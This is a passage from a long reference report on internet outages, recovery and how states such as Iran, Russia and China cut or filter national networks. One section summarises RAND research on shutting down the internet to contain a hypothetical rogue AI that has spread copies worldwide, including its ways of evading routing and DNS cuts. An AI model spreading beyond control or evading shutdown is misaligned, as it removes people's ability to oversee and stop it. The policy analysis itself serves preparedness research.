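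An attacker who stays active also lengthens an outage. *Defending KA-SAT*, by Viasat's security chiefs, Saunders and Colaluca, reports that their team worked out within 36 hours what had happened to the modems' memory, but that attacks on the network continued "with intensity for many weeks". If an attacker has an independent chance p of knocking out the network again after each repair, engineers will have to repair it 1/(1 − p) times on average, which is twice if p is 50% and five times if p is 80%. Five outages as long as the one at Rogers would last more than five days in total. AI makes this worse because an automated attacker can keep trying around the clock with little effort. Engineers usually respond by rebuilding from clean copies and changing every password before reconnecting, which is slower but makes p much smaller.

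A power cut can stop all other repairs. When the grid failed across mainland Spain and Portugal in April 2025, Cloudflare saw internet traffic fall by about 80% in Spain and 90% in Portugal within five hours, partly because batteries at mobile masts were running down. Power returned to almost everyone by the next morning. In a longer blackout, data centres would depend on deliveries of generator fuel, which suppliers would need phones to arrange. Grid operators also need communications to restart power stations in the right order.

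A global outage could create similar circular dependence almost everywhere. Rogers's new backup connections help only if the companies that provide them are still working. An engineer may need to download clean router software from the manufacturer's website, log in through a cloud company's password service, or look up instructions stored online. AI adds another dependence. A good model with access to the logs could probably have found Rogers's mistake in far less than 14 hours, but an operator that rents its model from a distant data centre would lose access to it in the same outage. Keeping a capable open-weight model on a machine in the operations centre, next to printed instructions and a satellite phone, would be a cheap precaution.

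### What makes recovery faster

Independent ownership of networks does the most to shorten an outage. Bell and Telus kept running while Rogers was down, and could lend it SIM cards, because they did not share its core network or its mistake. Even in a worldwide attack, some operators would probably escape because they used different equipment, had patched earlier or were not worth attacking. Each operator that recovers can carry traffic and messages for its neighbours. The internet can be restored in parts, and operators that do not need the same specialists can work in parallel.

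If management links do not run over the customer network, engineers can still reach equipment remotely during an outage and avoid the hours of travel that delayed repairs at both Facebook and Rogers. These links need as much protection as the network itself, because the attackers who damaged Viasat's modems got to them through its management network.

Engineers at rival companies also help each other without waiting for a contract. Rogers's technology chief contacted his counterparts little more than an hour after the change that caused its outage. The day after Facebook's outage, members of the North American network operators' mailing list were discussing its cause, and Thomas (2021), in *Better description of what happened*, suggested that the company keep a separate name server for internal use. Such cooperation works best when the people involved know each other and can still communicate,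 which is hard to do by mailing list for anyone who is offline.

### Switching it off on purpose

Some people have proposed deliberately shutting down the internet to stop a rogue AI, a system that acts outside human control in ways its developers did not intend. If copies of the AI had spread around the world, cutting the links between them might stop them from coordinating or spreading further. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American think tank RAND, examined whether this could work. He told Vox that people present such "wild options as viable possibilities". In the paper, he considered only measures that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice, and assumed a threat so severe that huge collateral damage might be acceptable.

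He considered three ways to do it, which a government could combine:

- **Routing:** The largest carriers, known as Tier 1 networks, could all withdraw their routes together, which would make nearly the whole internet unreachable. But there is no official list of these carriers, and most are probably based outside the United States. Other networks' monitoring systems would also notice the change and might reverse or filter it automatically.
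- **Naming:** The 12 root server operators could shut down or give false answers. Vermeer thought this might be the most manageable option, because nine of them have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But stored answers would keep names working for a while, and an AI could use numeric addresses instead.
- **Physical links:** Crews could disconnect undersea cables and internet exchange points, the sites where many networks meet to swap traffic. There are more than 1,500 exchange points. Vermeer estimated that disabling the 10 to 20 largest, along with important groups of cables, would disrupt most traffic. A complete disconnection would be impossible in any useful time, because satellites, land links and the private networks of large technology companies would remain.

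Coordination is hard mainly because nobody has authority over all these organisations. The US government could pressure American companies, but a shutdown through routing would need foreign carriers to act at the same time. Disconnecting the exchange points would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and nearly unanimous international agreement. A government that waited until the crisis to start negotiating would probably be too late. It would also have to ask other countries to halt their own payments, industrial systems and emergency services. Even if they agreed, the shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

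Governments might also disagree about what was happening. In a RAND exercise, participants playing US officials had to recommend an American response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential* reports that they needed to establish who or what was responsible to shape the international response. Establishing this takes time, and a country that suspected an American attack would be unlikely to switch off its networks if America asked.

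Vermeer concluded that existing tools were unlikely to be reliable, so governments should plan together in advance and focus on preventing such a crisis. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) also calls for emergency plans. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be "impossible". For the second kind, it recommends investing immediately in ways to limit what an AI could attack.

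### What an attacker would find harder, and easier

The American government has jurisdiction over nine root operators and several of the largest carriers. If even it could not count on switching off the internet, a hostile group would normally have much more trouble. The group would have to break into organisations that the government could order to act. Their engineers would also be working to undo the attack, whereas in a shutdown ordered by the government they would be helping to maintain the outage.

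But Vermeer set a higher standard than an attacker needs to meet. His shutdown had to stop a very capable AI from communicating at all, so he counted it as a failure if the AI could get by with numeric addresses or a few slow links. Most people could not get by that way, so losing the root would hurt ordinary users more than the AI it was meant to stop. His doubts about the plan are therefore not evidence that an attack on the same systems would be harmless.

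Making the damage last would still be difficult. Resolvers store answers for up to two days, so the root would have to stay down for about eight days before half of users had lost .com for a week. Long before that, the companies that run large resolvers could load a saved copy of the root file, which is small and public. Foreign carriers that withdrew their routes under American pressure could announce them again as soon as they changed their minds.

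A government shutdown in response to a rogue AI would count as an outage caused by AI, since nobody would have ordered it otherwise. It could also last longer than most attacks, because officials might refuse to reconnect until they were sure that every copy of the AI was gone, which could be very hard to prove. Shutting down the internet in one country is much easier than shutting it down globally, because a government can usually give orders to every operator in its country.

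## Understanding how a state separates its network

In January 2011 Egypt's government took almost the whole country offline by giving orders to a few internet providers. It is harder to cut off foreign services while keeping banks, shops and hospitals working, because the government also has to control domain names, traffic and software.

### Egypt's shutdown

Egypt's government ordered the cut during mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak. *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship* reconstructed it from public routing records. At 20:00 UTC on 27 January, the records contained 2,928 routes to blocks of Egyptian addresses. Operators withdrew 236 of them over about the next two hours. Then, from 22:12, just after midnight in Cairo, about 2,500 more disappeared within 20 minutes. By 23:30 only 176 were left, or 6%, and networks abroad no longer had routes for sending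 data to most of Egypt's 23 million users.

The order was easy to carry out because only a few large companies had international links, and most of their cables met at the Ramses Exchange in Cairo, the state telecom company's main hub.

The cut was incomplete. One provider, whose customers included the stock exchange and two large banks, kept all 83 of its routes until the evening of 31 January. Routes for IPv6, a newer kind of address that few people used then, stayed up throughout, probably because officials overlooked them. Some Egyptians also got online by dialling foreign providers over their landlines.

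Dainotti and colleagues checked the routing records against a "network telescope", a large block of unused addresses monitored from San Diego. Nobody has a reason to contact these addresses, so most of the traffic they receive comes from infected machines scanning at random. In 2011 much of it came from the Conficker worm. Conficker traffic from Egypt fell sharply at the time of the cut but did not stop, because withdrawing a route blocks incoming data but does not always block outgoing data.

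The routes began to return at 09:29 on 2 February, after about five and a half days, and more than 2,500 were back within half an hour. The shutdown had not ended the protests and may have brought more people onto the streets. Mubarak resigned nine days later.

The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, estimated that Egypt's shutdown cost about $90 million, or $18 million a day, as reported in AP's *Egypt internet clampdown cost $90 mln, OECD says* (2011). CIPESA's *OECD estimates economic impact of shutting down internet and mobile phone services* (2011) explains that this counts only lost revenue from the blocked services, so it is a minimum. It leaves out online shops, tourism and call centres, and the OECD expected more harm later if foreign companies stopped trusting Egypt's networks. The estimate also excludes the harm from hospitals losing access to online information, which Brookings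 (2016) lists among the effects.

### Orders to block particular sites

A government that wants to avoid those losses can order providers to block only certain sites. To do this, it needs legal authority, a list of sites and someone to check that providers obey. From 2012 Russia's regulator, Roskomnadzor, kept such a list but let each provider choose how to block the sites. Roya Ensafi, who studied the system, called this patchwork "quite effective and very difficult for users to circumvent" in the University of Michigan's *How Russia’s online censorship could jeopardize internet freedom worldwide* (2019). *Towards a Russian Internet?* (D'Ortona, Lehne and Zhuang, 2026) reports that its effectiveness varied a lot between sites and providers. Both can be true, because a workaround that defeats one provider's method may fail on another's.

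The cheapest method is to block sites by name. The internet provider's lookup server gives a false answer, or no answer, for a banned site. This blocks the whole site even if only one page is illegal, and users can often avoid the block by using a foreign lookup server.

Providers can also drop all data for certain numeric addresses. This disrupts more unrelated sites, because sites often share addresses and a banned service can move to new ones. When Roskomnadzor tried to block the messaging app Telegram in 2018, it blocked millions of addresses belonging to Amazon's and Google's clouds. Many unrelated services failed, but Telegram kept working.

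To get around either method, people can use a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel to a computer abroad that fetches the blocked page for them.

### Reading the traffic

To block VPNs, a government needs equipment for deep packet inspection, which means examining traffic as it passes. Encryption hides the contents of a web page, but a browser usually sends the site's name unencrypted at the start of the connection. The equipment can read the name and break the connection.

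*Iran's Stealth Internet Blackout* (2025) reports tests from June 2025 in which Iran's filter did this. Connections to Instagram broke off as soon as the browser had sent the site's name, while connections to Google went through. The filter also let through only name lookups and ordinary web traffic, and silently dropped everything else, including common VPN protocols and the protocol engineers use to manage servers remotely. Users can respond by disguising VPN traffic as ordinary web browsing, and censors then look for signs of the disguise.

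A 2019 Russian law required every internet provider to install state-supplied inspection boxes, known as TSPU. Xue, Mixon-Baca and colleagues (*TSPU*, 2022) tested about four million Russian addresses from abroad and found more than a million behind such a box, in 650 networks. About 70% of those addresses were at most two network steps from a box. Roskomnadzor controls the boxes centrally, so it can block a site everywhere at once without relying on the providers' skill or cooperation.

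Traffic has to pass through the boxes, so a faulty update sent to all of them, like CrowdStrike's in 2024, could accidentally cut off millions of people.

### Few gateways or many

Russia needed so many boxes because its traffic leaves the country through so many networks. *Borders and Gateways* (Leyba, Edwards and colleagues, 2019) compares countries by the number of border networks a government would have to control to intercept 90% of the paths to other countries. Suppose four border networks carry 50%, 30%, 12% and 8% of a country's paths. The largest three carry 92%, so the count is three.

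In 2018 the count for China was two, and the larger of the two networks carried more than 80% of the paths. In Russia, Brazil and the United States, the largest border network carried only about 10%. These figures come from simulated routes and count every path equally, regardless of the size of the networks it connects, so they show how a country's links are arranged better than where its traffic goes.

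Many countries are closer to China's arrangement. In 2012 the monitoring company Renesys found 61 countries where only one or two companies connected directly to foreign providers. According to Gizmodo's *Could an Internet Blackout Happen in Your Country*, Renesys suggested thinking of the number of these companies as the number of phone calls it would take to cut the country off. *Quantifying Nations' Exposure to Traffic Observation and Selective Tampering* (Gamero-Garrido, Carisimo and colleagues, 2021) found 34 countries where the operator of a single network could observe traffic to more than 40% of the country's addresses.

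A government can create such gateways by restricting who may operate international links. If the gateways lack capacity, international traffic becomes slower or more expensive. The whole country also depends on the engineers and security of a few companies, so a mistake like the one at Rogers, or a break-in at a gateway, could take everyone offline. Users can bypass a gateway only with a separate connection out of the country, such as a satellite terminal or, near a border, a foreign mobile network.

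Leyba and colleagues found that countries with fewer gateways tend to have less internet freedom. Estonia and Iceland are exceptions. They have few gateways, mainly because they are small, and are among the freest countries online. Having many gateways also gives little protection against a shutdown. *A quarter of world's Internet users rely on infrastructure at high risk* (Patringenaru, 2022) reports that Bangladesh went from two international providers to more than 30 after it opened the market to private firms. In July 2024 its government was still able to take the country offline for days because it licensed all of them.

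### National names, certificates and apps

The measures described so far take services away. To keep domestic sites working without foreign help, a state also needs its own version of some shared systems.

A national DNS keeps a copy of the root's data and the country's own domains on servers inside the country. Russian providers have had to support such a system since 2021, according to CFR's *Russia's War Against Ukraine is Catalyzing Internet Fragmentation*. The copy is a sensible backup as long as it matches the original. If the state changes entries, resolvers that check DNSSEC signatures will reject them unless the state also makes those resolvers trust its own key. Where resolvers accept the changes, two people in different countries could type the same name and reach different sites, which is part of what a full split means. Users can avoid the changed entries by using a foreign lookup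 server, unless the inspection equipment intercepts the request.

National certificates are harder to introduce, because browser makers decide which certificate authorities to trust. A state can persuade them, promote its own browser or make users install its certificate by hand. In 2019, Kazakhstan tried to make users install a certificate that would have let it decrypt their traffic to sites such as Google and Facebook. Google, Mozilla and Apple then made their browsers reject it, even for users who had installed it. A state can also set up a national authority for reasons other than surveillance, such as keeping domestic sites running when foreign authorities refuse to serve them, but visitors with ordinary browsers will see warnings.

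Domestic replacements for foreign apps take longest, because they need programmers, money and a large home market. Leyba and colleagues note that China's blocks on Twitter and WhatsApp left people with Weibo and WeChat, where the companies can delete posts. OSW's *The Great Russian Firewall* reports that Russia has also been pushing harder to replace foreign platforms. Switching to a replacement cuts people off from contacts abroad, so some keep using the foreign app through a VPN, but it becomes less useful as their friends leave. The network effects that Mueller expects to hold the internet together can therefore help a government once most of its citizens have moved to a domestic service.

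### Allowlists

The methods described above block only what the state has banned, while an allowlist blocks everything the state has not approved. This defeats most VPNs because their servers are not on the list. Users are left with satellite links or help from someone who has better access.

An allowlist needs inspection equipment nearly everywhere. According to a count cited by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, operators had introduced allowlists in 57 of Russia's more than 80 regions. Carnegie thinks the other regions had none mainly because some operators still lacked the equipment. Even approved sites malfunctioned, probably in part because a web page often loads its map, login form or payment button from other companies' servers, so approving the site's own address isn't enough.

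Someone also has to decide what goes on the list. Carnegie found no official way to apply for a place on Russia's list, and companies left off it complained that approved rivals had an unfair advantage. Iran approved some users as well as some services. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) describes a trial in which businesspeople could get international access if they proved their identity in person, registered a fixed address and signed a promise not to misuse the access.

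### Why a separate network is hard to run

The services that Iran allowed after its January shutdown show which ones are hard for a country to replace. They included Google search, Gmail, Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Maps, ChatGPT and GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

A typical application combines hundreds of libraries, and programming tools download many of them from foreign sites each time programmers build a new version. If the state cuts its foreign connections, the existing version keeps running, but programmers may be unable to build the next one. A country can keep copies of popular libraries at home, but these stop receiving security fixes as soon as the country disconnects. Phones and computers miss their updates too. Because AI is finding so many flaws, a network that cannot get patches would soon become much easier to attack.

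Payments and cloud hosting fail more obviously. A national card system can settle purchases between local banks, but not a purchase from a foreign shop. A local company whose database is in a foreign data centre immediately loses access to it. Even data sent between two networks in the same country may pass through another country, so cutting the links at the border can disconnect them from each other.

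Other failures take weeks to appear. Computers correct their clocks using time servers, some of them abroad. A cheap clock that loses its server might drift by two seconds a day, and many login codes change every 30 seconds, so logins could start to fail after a couple of weeks. Many sites use free 90-day certificates from foreign authorities and renew them after 60 days, so these certificates have between 30 and 90 days left when the state cuts foreign connections. If renewal dates are evenly spread, about 93% would expire during an 86-day shutdown, the length of Iran's second one in 2026, unless the government let renewals through.

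Tests can expose failures that appear quickly. Russian officials have disconnected parts of the North Caucasus to "develop scenarios" for cutting access to the foreign internet, according to ISDP (2026), a Stockholm research institute. Cuts to mobile data have revealed dependencies few people had considered. *Kremlin Tests Out Its 'Nuclear Option' for the Internet in Russia* (Zair-Bek, 2026) reports that when central Moscow lost mobile internet in March 2026, couriers stopped working and card terminals in cafés failed. The Bangladeshi news agency UNB reports that parents could not remotely monitor diabetic children, and that blocks on inactive SIM cards caused problems for utility meters and cars.

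Those problems came from losing mobile data rather than foreign services, so wired connections would have avoided many of them. The problems still suggest that officials cannot list every dependency in advance. A one-day test would also miss the expiring certificates and drifting clocks. A government can fix what each test reveals, so repeated tests are a better sign of serious preparation than a law or a speech.

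### Measuring separation from outside

Route records accurately showed Egypt's shutdown, but they became misleading within weeks. On the night of 19 February 2011, Libya's state operator withdrew its routes and restored them after about an hour. The San Diego telescope still received almost no traffic from Libya until morning. The government had apparently started dropping data at a firewall while leaving the routes in place. In March it blocked the internet for nearly four days without withdrawing any routes.

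Iran has made the same change. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that the share of Iranian address blocks with a public route fell from 85% to 55% in the 2019 shutdown but barely moved in the 86-day shutdown that ended on 26 May 2026. The study compared three measurements around the 2026 shutdown.

| Measurement | Early January | During the shutdown | Afterwards |
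|---|---|---|---|
| Address blocks with a public route | 88% | 86% | 86% |
| Address blocks that answered a probe | – | About 2% | About 10.5% |
| Computers found by an internet-wide scan | 935,000 | About 11,000 | 3.34 million |

In the last row, the number of Iranian computers online appears to more than triple because a device at the gateway was sending fake replies on behalf of addresses that nobody used. The probes undercount working computers because the researchers tried one address in each block and many computers don't reply to unsolicited messages. Some networks that seemed to survive the shutdown connected through other countries and had never been behind Iran's gateway.

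The Internet Outage Detection and Analysis project (IODA), at Georgia Tech, combines routing data, network telescope traffic and probes of 4.2 million small address blocks, each probed at least once every ten minutes. It can detect an outage but not its cause. D'Ortona and colleagues found that IODA recorded roughly 100 times as many disruptions in Russia as the digital rights group Access Now, which counts only those it can confidently trace to a deliberate decision. IODA's count therefore includes many ordinary faults, while Access Now's omits shutdowns that can't be proven deliberate. IODA also has trouble detecting local cuts to mobile service, because operators often put many phones behind one address.

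The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI) measures filtering from inside a country. Volunteers run an app that tries to reach websites and messaging services, then compares the results with those from an uncensored connection. This can reveal a block on a single app, which IODA would not detect. But the results depend on where volunteers live and what risks they will take. *Measuring and Evading Turkmenistan's Internet Censorship* (2023) found relatively few data points from OONI and similar projects for that country, so a lack of recorded blocks there is weak evidence that the internet is free.

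Traffic volumes show how much internet access people have. After Iran restored connections in late January 2026, probes from outside reached many more of its networks, but traffic stayed at about a quarter of its earlier level, which is consistent with an allowlist. Companies such as Cloudflare and Kentik publish these figures, but each sees only part of the internet, and a holiday or power cut can also reduce traffic. They cannot see activity on a purely domestic network, so a country with a working separate network can look much like one in a blackout.

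The apparent length of a shutdown also depends on how it is measured. Aceto and colleagues date the end of Iran's January shutdown to the 18th, when the first traffic returned, while Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka date it to the 25th.

To judge whether a country could manage without the global internet, researchers can look up where its popular sites keep their servers. *Country-in-the-Middle* (Ukani, Izhikevich and colleagues, 2025) studies this for government sites and also traces which other countries the traffic crosses. A high share of sites hosted at home can overstate a country's independence, because those sites may depend on services hosted abroad. Suppose 80% of popular sites are hosted at home, and each site also needs five other services, each with an independent 80% chance of being hosted at home. Only 0.8^6, or about 26%, of the sites would work fully after a disconnection. The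 real share would probably be higher, because sites that avoid one foreign service tend to avoid others, but only an actual disconnection would reveal it.

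## Measuring how far countries have gone

North Korea is the only country that clearly meets the definition of standing separation, in which ordinary users can normally reach only domestic or approved services. Most Iranians were limited to such services for 86 days in 2026 before the government reconnected them. Russia is moving towards standing separation, mainly on mobile networks. China has filtered foreign sites for more than 20 years without leaving the global internet.

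| Country | Usual condition in late 2026 | Most severe recent cut |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Standing separation | – |
| China | Filtering | 74 minutes without most foreign websites, August 2025 |
| Iran | Filtering, with better access for selected groups | 86 days, February to May 2026 |
| Russia | Filtering, with mobile cuts and allowlists | Repeated mobile cuts since May 2025 |
| Myanmar | Filtering, with shutdowns in conflict areas | 95 shutdowns in 2025 |
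| Afghanistan | Filtering | About two days nationwide, autumn 2025 |

### North Korea never joined

North Koreans who go online nearly always use Kwangmyong, a domestic network of state-approved sites. A few thousand officials, researchers and foreign residents probably have access to the global internet, though nobody outside the government has a reliable count. The country has 26 million people but announces only about 1,000 internet addresses. It connects to the rest of the world through one Chinese and one Russian carrier.

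North Korea's government says it is protecting the country from hostile foreign culture, and a 2020 law sets severe punishments for distributing South Korean films and music. Human rights groups say the real aim is to stop people from learning how others live.

North Korea is a poor guide to what other governments will do. Its people never had the global internet, and few of its businesses need foreign services. Iran and Russia, by contrast, would have to take away services that tens of millions of people already use.

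### China's filter

China blocks Google, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram and WhatsApp for all of its about 1.1 billion internet users. The Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) lists this as the longest shutdown in its data, at 2,556 days by the end of 2025. The blocking has lasted longer than that, because the data begin in January 2019 and China blocked Facebook in 2009.

Chinese networks still exchange routes with the rest of the world, and companies can lease approved international lines. China counts as filtering under the definitions used here because users can normally open a foreign site that is not on the blocklist. The Internet Society nevertheless describes the Chinese internet as a national intranet, because Chinese search engines and social networks have replaced the blocked ones. Someone who mainly uses WeChat and other Chinese apps might not notice losing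 access to foreign sites.

Chinese officials defend the system as "cyber sovereignty", the right of each country to govern its own internet and keep out illegal content. Research cited by D'Ortona and colleagues suggests a narrower priority, because censors on Chinese social media tolerated a good deal of criticism but removed posts that could lead people to organise.

Early on 20 August 2025, the filter broke connections on the port used by encrypted websites, which cut China off from most of the foreign web for 74 minutes. Officials did not explain it, and it may have been a mistake or a test. Either way, the filter can evidently block most foreign sites at once while leaving every network route in place.

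Filtering also differs within China. In *A Wall Behind A Wall* (2025), Mingshi Wu and colleagues describe a second filter that inspects traffic leaving Henan, a province of almost 100 million people. It sometimes blocked ten times as many sites as the national filter, so a page could load in Beijing but fail in Henan. Provincial controls let officials respond to local unrest without disrupting the whole economy. China went much further in 2009, when it cut off most internet access in Xinjiang for about ten months after riots there.

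### Selling the filter abroad

In September 2025, somebody leaked more than 500 gigabytes of files linked to Geedge Networks, a Chinese company associated with Fang Binxing, the engineer often called the father of China's firewall. Amnesty International, journalists and technical researchers studied the files and concluded that Geedge had supplied filtering and surveillance systems to Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar, and had worked for provinces in China.

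The effects are clearest in Myanmar. Freedom House's *Myanmar freedom on the net 2025* attributes a sharp deterioration in internet freedom to new inspection technology, which the military used to block VPNs. TechRadar's *Global internet freedoms deteriorated (again) in 2025* reports that China is helping Pakistan build a filtering system like its own. Western companies have sold such equipment too, and Amnesty traced an earlier version of Pakistan's filter to Sandvine, a firm then based in Canada.

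A government that buys a finished filtering system from Geedge avoids years of development. But the purchase doesn't give it a domestic replacement for WhatsApp or a market large enough to support one. The government can therefore become much better at filtering without getting much closer to a network that works by itself.

### Five cuts in Iran

Iran opened the first part of its National Information Network in 2016. The network carries domestic banking, government services and local apps, and officials have promoted it as faster, cheaper and more secure than foreign services. It also makes cutting foreign access less damaging for the government. IODA's *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* and its later *From War to Sovereignty* (2026) trace how the shutdown method changed.

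| Start | Length | What kept working |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2019 | Under five days | The domestic network, for most people |
| September 2022 | About 100 hours, over two weeks of nightly mobile cuts | Fixed lines |
| June 2025 | Four days | The domestic network and approved services |
| 8 January 2026 | Nearly 20 days | Almost nothing at first |
| 28 February 2026 | 86 days | The domestic network, and global access for selected groups |

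Other counts differ. New Lines Magazine says the June 2025 restrictions lasted several weeks, and Cloudflare counts 88 days for the last shutdown.

Iran's 2019 and 2022 internet cuts came during mass protests. In June 2025, during the war with Israel, the government said it was cutting access to prevent the enemy from using Iranian networks. This explanation was plausible, since hackers who support Israel had attacked an Iranian bank and a cryptocurrency exchange that week. But the cut also made it harder for civilians under bombardment to find information.

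The January 2026 shutdown is much harder to defend on those grounds, because it began during protests over the cost of living. *Iran's internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation* (Prakash, 2026) estimated that it cut off 92 million people, which is roughly Iran's whole population rather than its number of internet users. Access Now's annual report, *Rising repression meets global resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), describes the shutdown as a clear attempt to hide human rights abuses. It cites a count of 7,002 confirmed killings by 12 February, with more than 11,730 cases still under investigation.

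The shutdown also seems to have been badly planned. Project Ainita, a digital rights group, said the government appeared to have rushed, because it took down the domestic network and cut off even the people whose special SIM cards were supposed to keep them online. Officials began restoring approved services after about ten days.

They avoided that mistake after the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February. The domestic network kept running, and Google Search came back in a restricted form. On 14 April, the government officially introduced "Internet Pro", which gave selected people and businesses global access. IPinfo, an internet data company, says those eligible include holders of commercial cards, registered freelancers, academics and some industries. The company found in its scans that state networks, universities and some cloud providers stayed connected, which fits that list.

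Selective access also affected what the rest of the world heard about the war. ASL19's *Internet Shutdown For The Many, Access For The Few* (2026) found that approved accounts kept posting on X while most Iranians could not reply. Official accounts gained hundreds of millions of views in the first weeks, often with AI-generated content.

The fact-checking group FactNameh estimated that the shutdown cost about $40 million a day, or $3.4 billion over 86 days. Online retail collapsed despite Internet Pro. About 10 million Iranians depend on the digital economy. Iran's two shutdowns in 2026 covered about 106 of the year's first 146 days.

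### What came back in Iran

On 26 May, Iran's vice-president announced that restoration had begun, and Cloudflare (2026) confirmed a partial return. Traffic later rose to as much as 90% of its earlier level and then settled at about 59%, according to IT Brief UK.

Ordinary people regained foreign access after the reconnection, so IODA had overstated the change a month earlier when it wrote that the war appeared to have started "a permanent new Internet reality". But the filtering and the privileges remained. In June, Habibinia (2026) reported in *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* that connections had become slower and that Instagram and TikTok were extremely hard to reach even with a VPN. In August, Gooya News published messages from users who said that only people with Internet Pro could connect properly, and that they paid about ten times the normal price.

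These accounts come from individual users and media critical of the government, so they can't show how common the problems are. In September, Vesti.az reported that the authorities had restored international access to its level before the latest restrictions. Even that access was heavily filtered, and Cloudflare's traffic figures suggest people were using the foreign internet much less than before. *Iran Regime's Internet Restrictions Threaten Universities, Scientific Progress, and Young People's Future* (Novak, 2026), an article on an opposition site, says restrictions and rising prices were still harming universities in November.

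The government has not fully explained why it reconnected, but cost must have been a large part of the reason. Some senior officials also doubt that filtering makes Iran safer. First Vice-President Mohammad Reza Aref said in September that filtering weakens the state's control because so many people use VPNs to get around it. He linked this to security problems during the recent wars. His argument supports lighter filtering, but another official could use the same facts to argue for an allowlist, which most VPNs cannot get through.

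### Russia's sovereign internet

President Vladimir Putin signed Russia's "sovereign internet" law in May 2019, and most of it took effect that November. Its sponsors said Russia needed to be able to keep its network running if the United States tried to cut it off. Besides the inspection boxes and the national naming system, the law requires regular exercises and lets Roskomnadzor take central control of traffic in an emergency. Critics objected that the government could use the same tools to cut off foreign services.

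The government has since used the system mostly as its critics feared. Within weeks of invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia blocked Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, along with many independent news sites. By the end of 2025 the social media blocks had lasted 1,404 days. D'Ortona and colleagues found that blocking and disruption had risen sharply since the invasion, and they argue that replacing each provider's separate filters with central equipment made this possible.

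There is less evidence that Russia could run its network alone. Officials called an exercise in December 2019 a success but published few details. In December 2024, people in Dagestan, Chechnya and Ingushetia lost many foreign services for about a day, in some cases even with a VPN. A cut that short shows little about whether Russian banks, factories and hospitals could manage without the global internet for a month.

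Messaging apps have been the government's main target since 2025. In August of that year Roskomnadzor restricted calls on WhatsApp and Telegram, saying that criminals used them for fraud and sabotage. It blocked WhatsApp entirely in February 2026. The government has also promoted Max, a messenger from the Russian company VK, and since September 2025 has required sellers to install it on new phones and tablets. The government says Max is a secure national service, but critics expect the security services to read messages sent on it.

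Max is also on the allowlist, so it keeps working when an operator restricts mobile data and foreign messengers fail. Each restriction therefore gives people another reason to switch to it.

### Drones, phones and certificates

Russian operators began cutting mobile data across much of the country in May 2025, and officials said this was to protect people from Ukrainian drones. The drones that attacked Russian airfields the next month did use local mobile networks. But many drones can fly without a phone signal, and Access Now (2026) links the disruptions to major political events as well as to alleged drone threats.

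In September 2025 the government introduced an allowlist for use during these cuts, and operators in most regions have since adopted it. Russians with wired broadband still have a filtered connection to the global internet, but their phones may sometimes reach only approved services.

By this report's one-year test, mobile users are already in standing separation wherever operators have kept these limits on most of the time since September 2025. Nobody has counted these users, because operators turn the limits on and off by district. They are probably a small share of Russia's roughly 130 million internet users, and many of them can connect another way at home. Freedom House reports that between June 2025 and May 2026, Russia and Iran both sped up their efforts to cut connections to the global internet.

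Foreign companies are pushing Russia in the same direction. In June 2026 *Argumenty i Fakty*, a Russian newspaper, reported that experts had warned that revoking Russian sites' TLS certificates could help split the internet into national segments. Russia set up a national certificate authority in 2022, after foreign ones stopped serving some sanctioned organisations. The browser made by the Russian company Yandex accepts this authority's certificates, but Chrome does not.

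A widespread move to national certificates would bring Russia closer to a full split than anything it has done so far, because Russian and foreign browsers would no longer accept the same sites as genuine. The sites would still use the same protocols, though, and browser makers could remove the difference by trusting the Russian certificate authority.

### Myanmar and Afghanistan

Myanmar had at least 95 shutdowns in 2025, more than any other country. The military government that took power in 2021 imposed 76 of them, and eight other groups or governments imposed the rest. The eight included resistance forces, who said they had shut down satellite connections to stop leaks about air strikes, and Thailand and China, which cut services across the border.

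Most of the cuts hit towns and villages in areas of active fighting. An aid worker told Radio Free Asia that people ran to shelters as soon as their phones lost signal, because they had learned that an air strike usually followed. The military's nationwide block on Facebook and other platforms began as an emergency measure the day after the coup and had lasted more than 1,700 days by the end of 2025. Myanmar therefore combines permanent filtering with local shutdowns, but it does not have standing separation, because people who can get online can still reach many foreign sites.

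Afghanistan's Taliban government imposed a much broader shutdown. In September 2025 it began cutting off fibre-optic internet in several provinces to "curb immorality", and on 29 September it took the whole country offline. Rosson and Anthonio report that this affected more than 43 million people, and stress that the internet had been the last source of outside information for women and girls barred from education and work. The shutdown disrupted banks and airlines almost immediately. Service returned after about two days, reportedly on the prime minister's orders. Taliban officials then denied banning the internet and blamed old cables, but restrictions on social media followed within days.

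Afghanistan had no domestic network that could keep banks and airports running, so its government had to choose between full access for everyone and almost none. Iran could hold out for 86 days partly because it had a domestic network.

### What a count of shutdowns leaves out

Access Now counted 313 internet shutdowns in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Wars and other conflicts triggered 125 of the 2025 shutdowns, protests and political instability 64, elections 12, and school exams 11. Some shutdowns fall into more than one of these categories.

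The increase is smaller than it first looked. In late 2025, Schneier on Security's *How Governments Turn the Internet into a Weapon* (2025) gave the total for 2024 as 296, but researchers have since found eight more. The 2025 figure will probably rise too.

The mix of shutdowns that Access Now counts has also changed. Blocks on social media and messaging platforms rose from 58 in 2023 to 77 in 2024 and 94 in 2025. If each block counts as one shutdown in the total, as seems likely, all other shutdowns fell from 231 to 227 and then to 219, and the whole increase in the total came from filtering, as the term is used in this reference.

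Access Now counts very different events as shutdowns. Its entries include the 14 hours in January 2025 when TikTok was unavailable in the United States, Lithuania's block on two Russian social networks, and the cut on Annobón, a small island in Equatorial Guinea that has had no internet access since July 2024. Its 2025 list has two entries for China and none for North Korea, because North Korea never connected its people to the internet and so has no public access to shut down.

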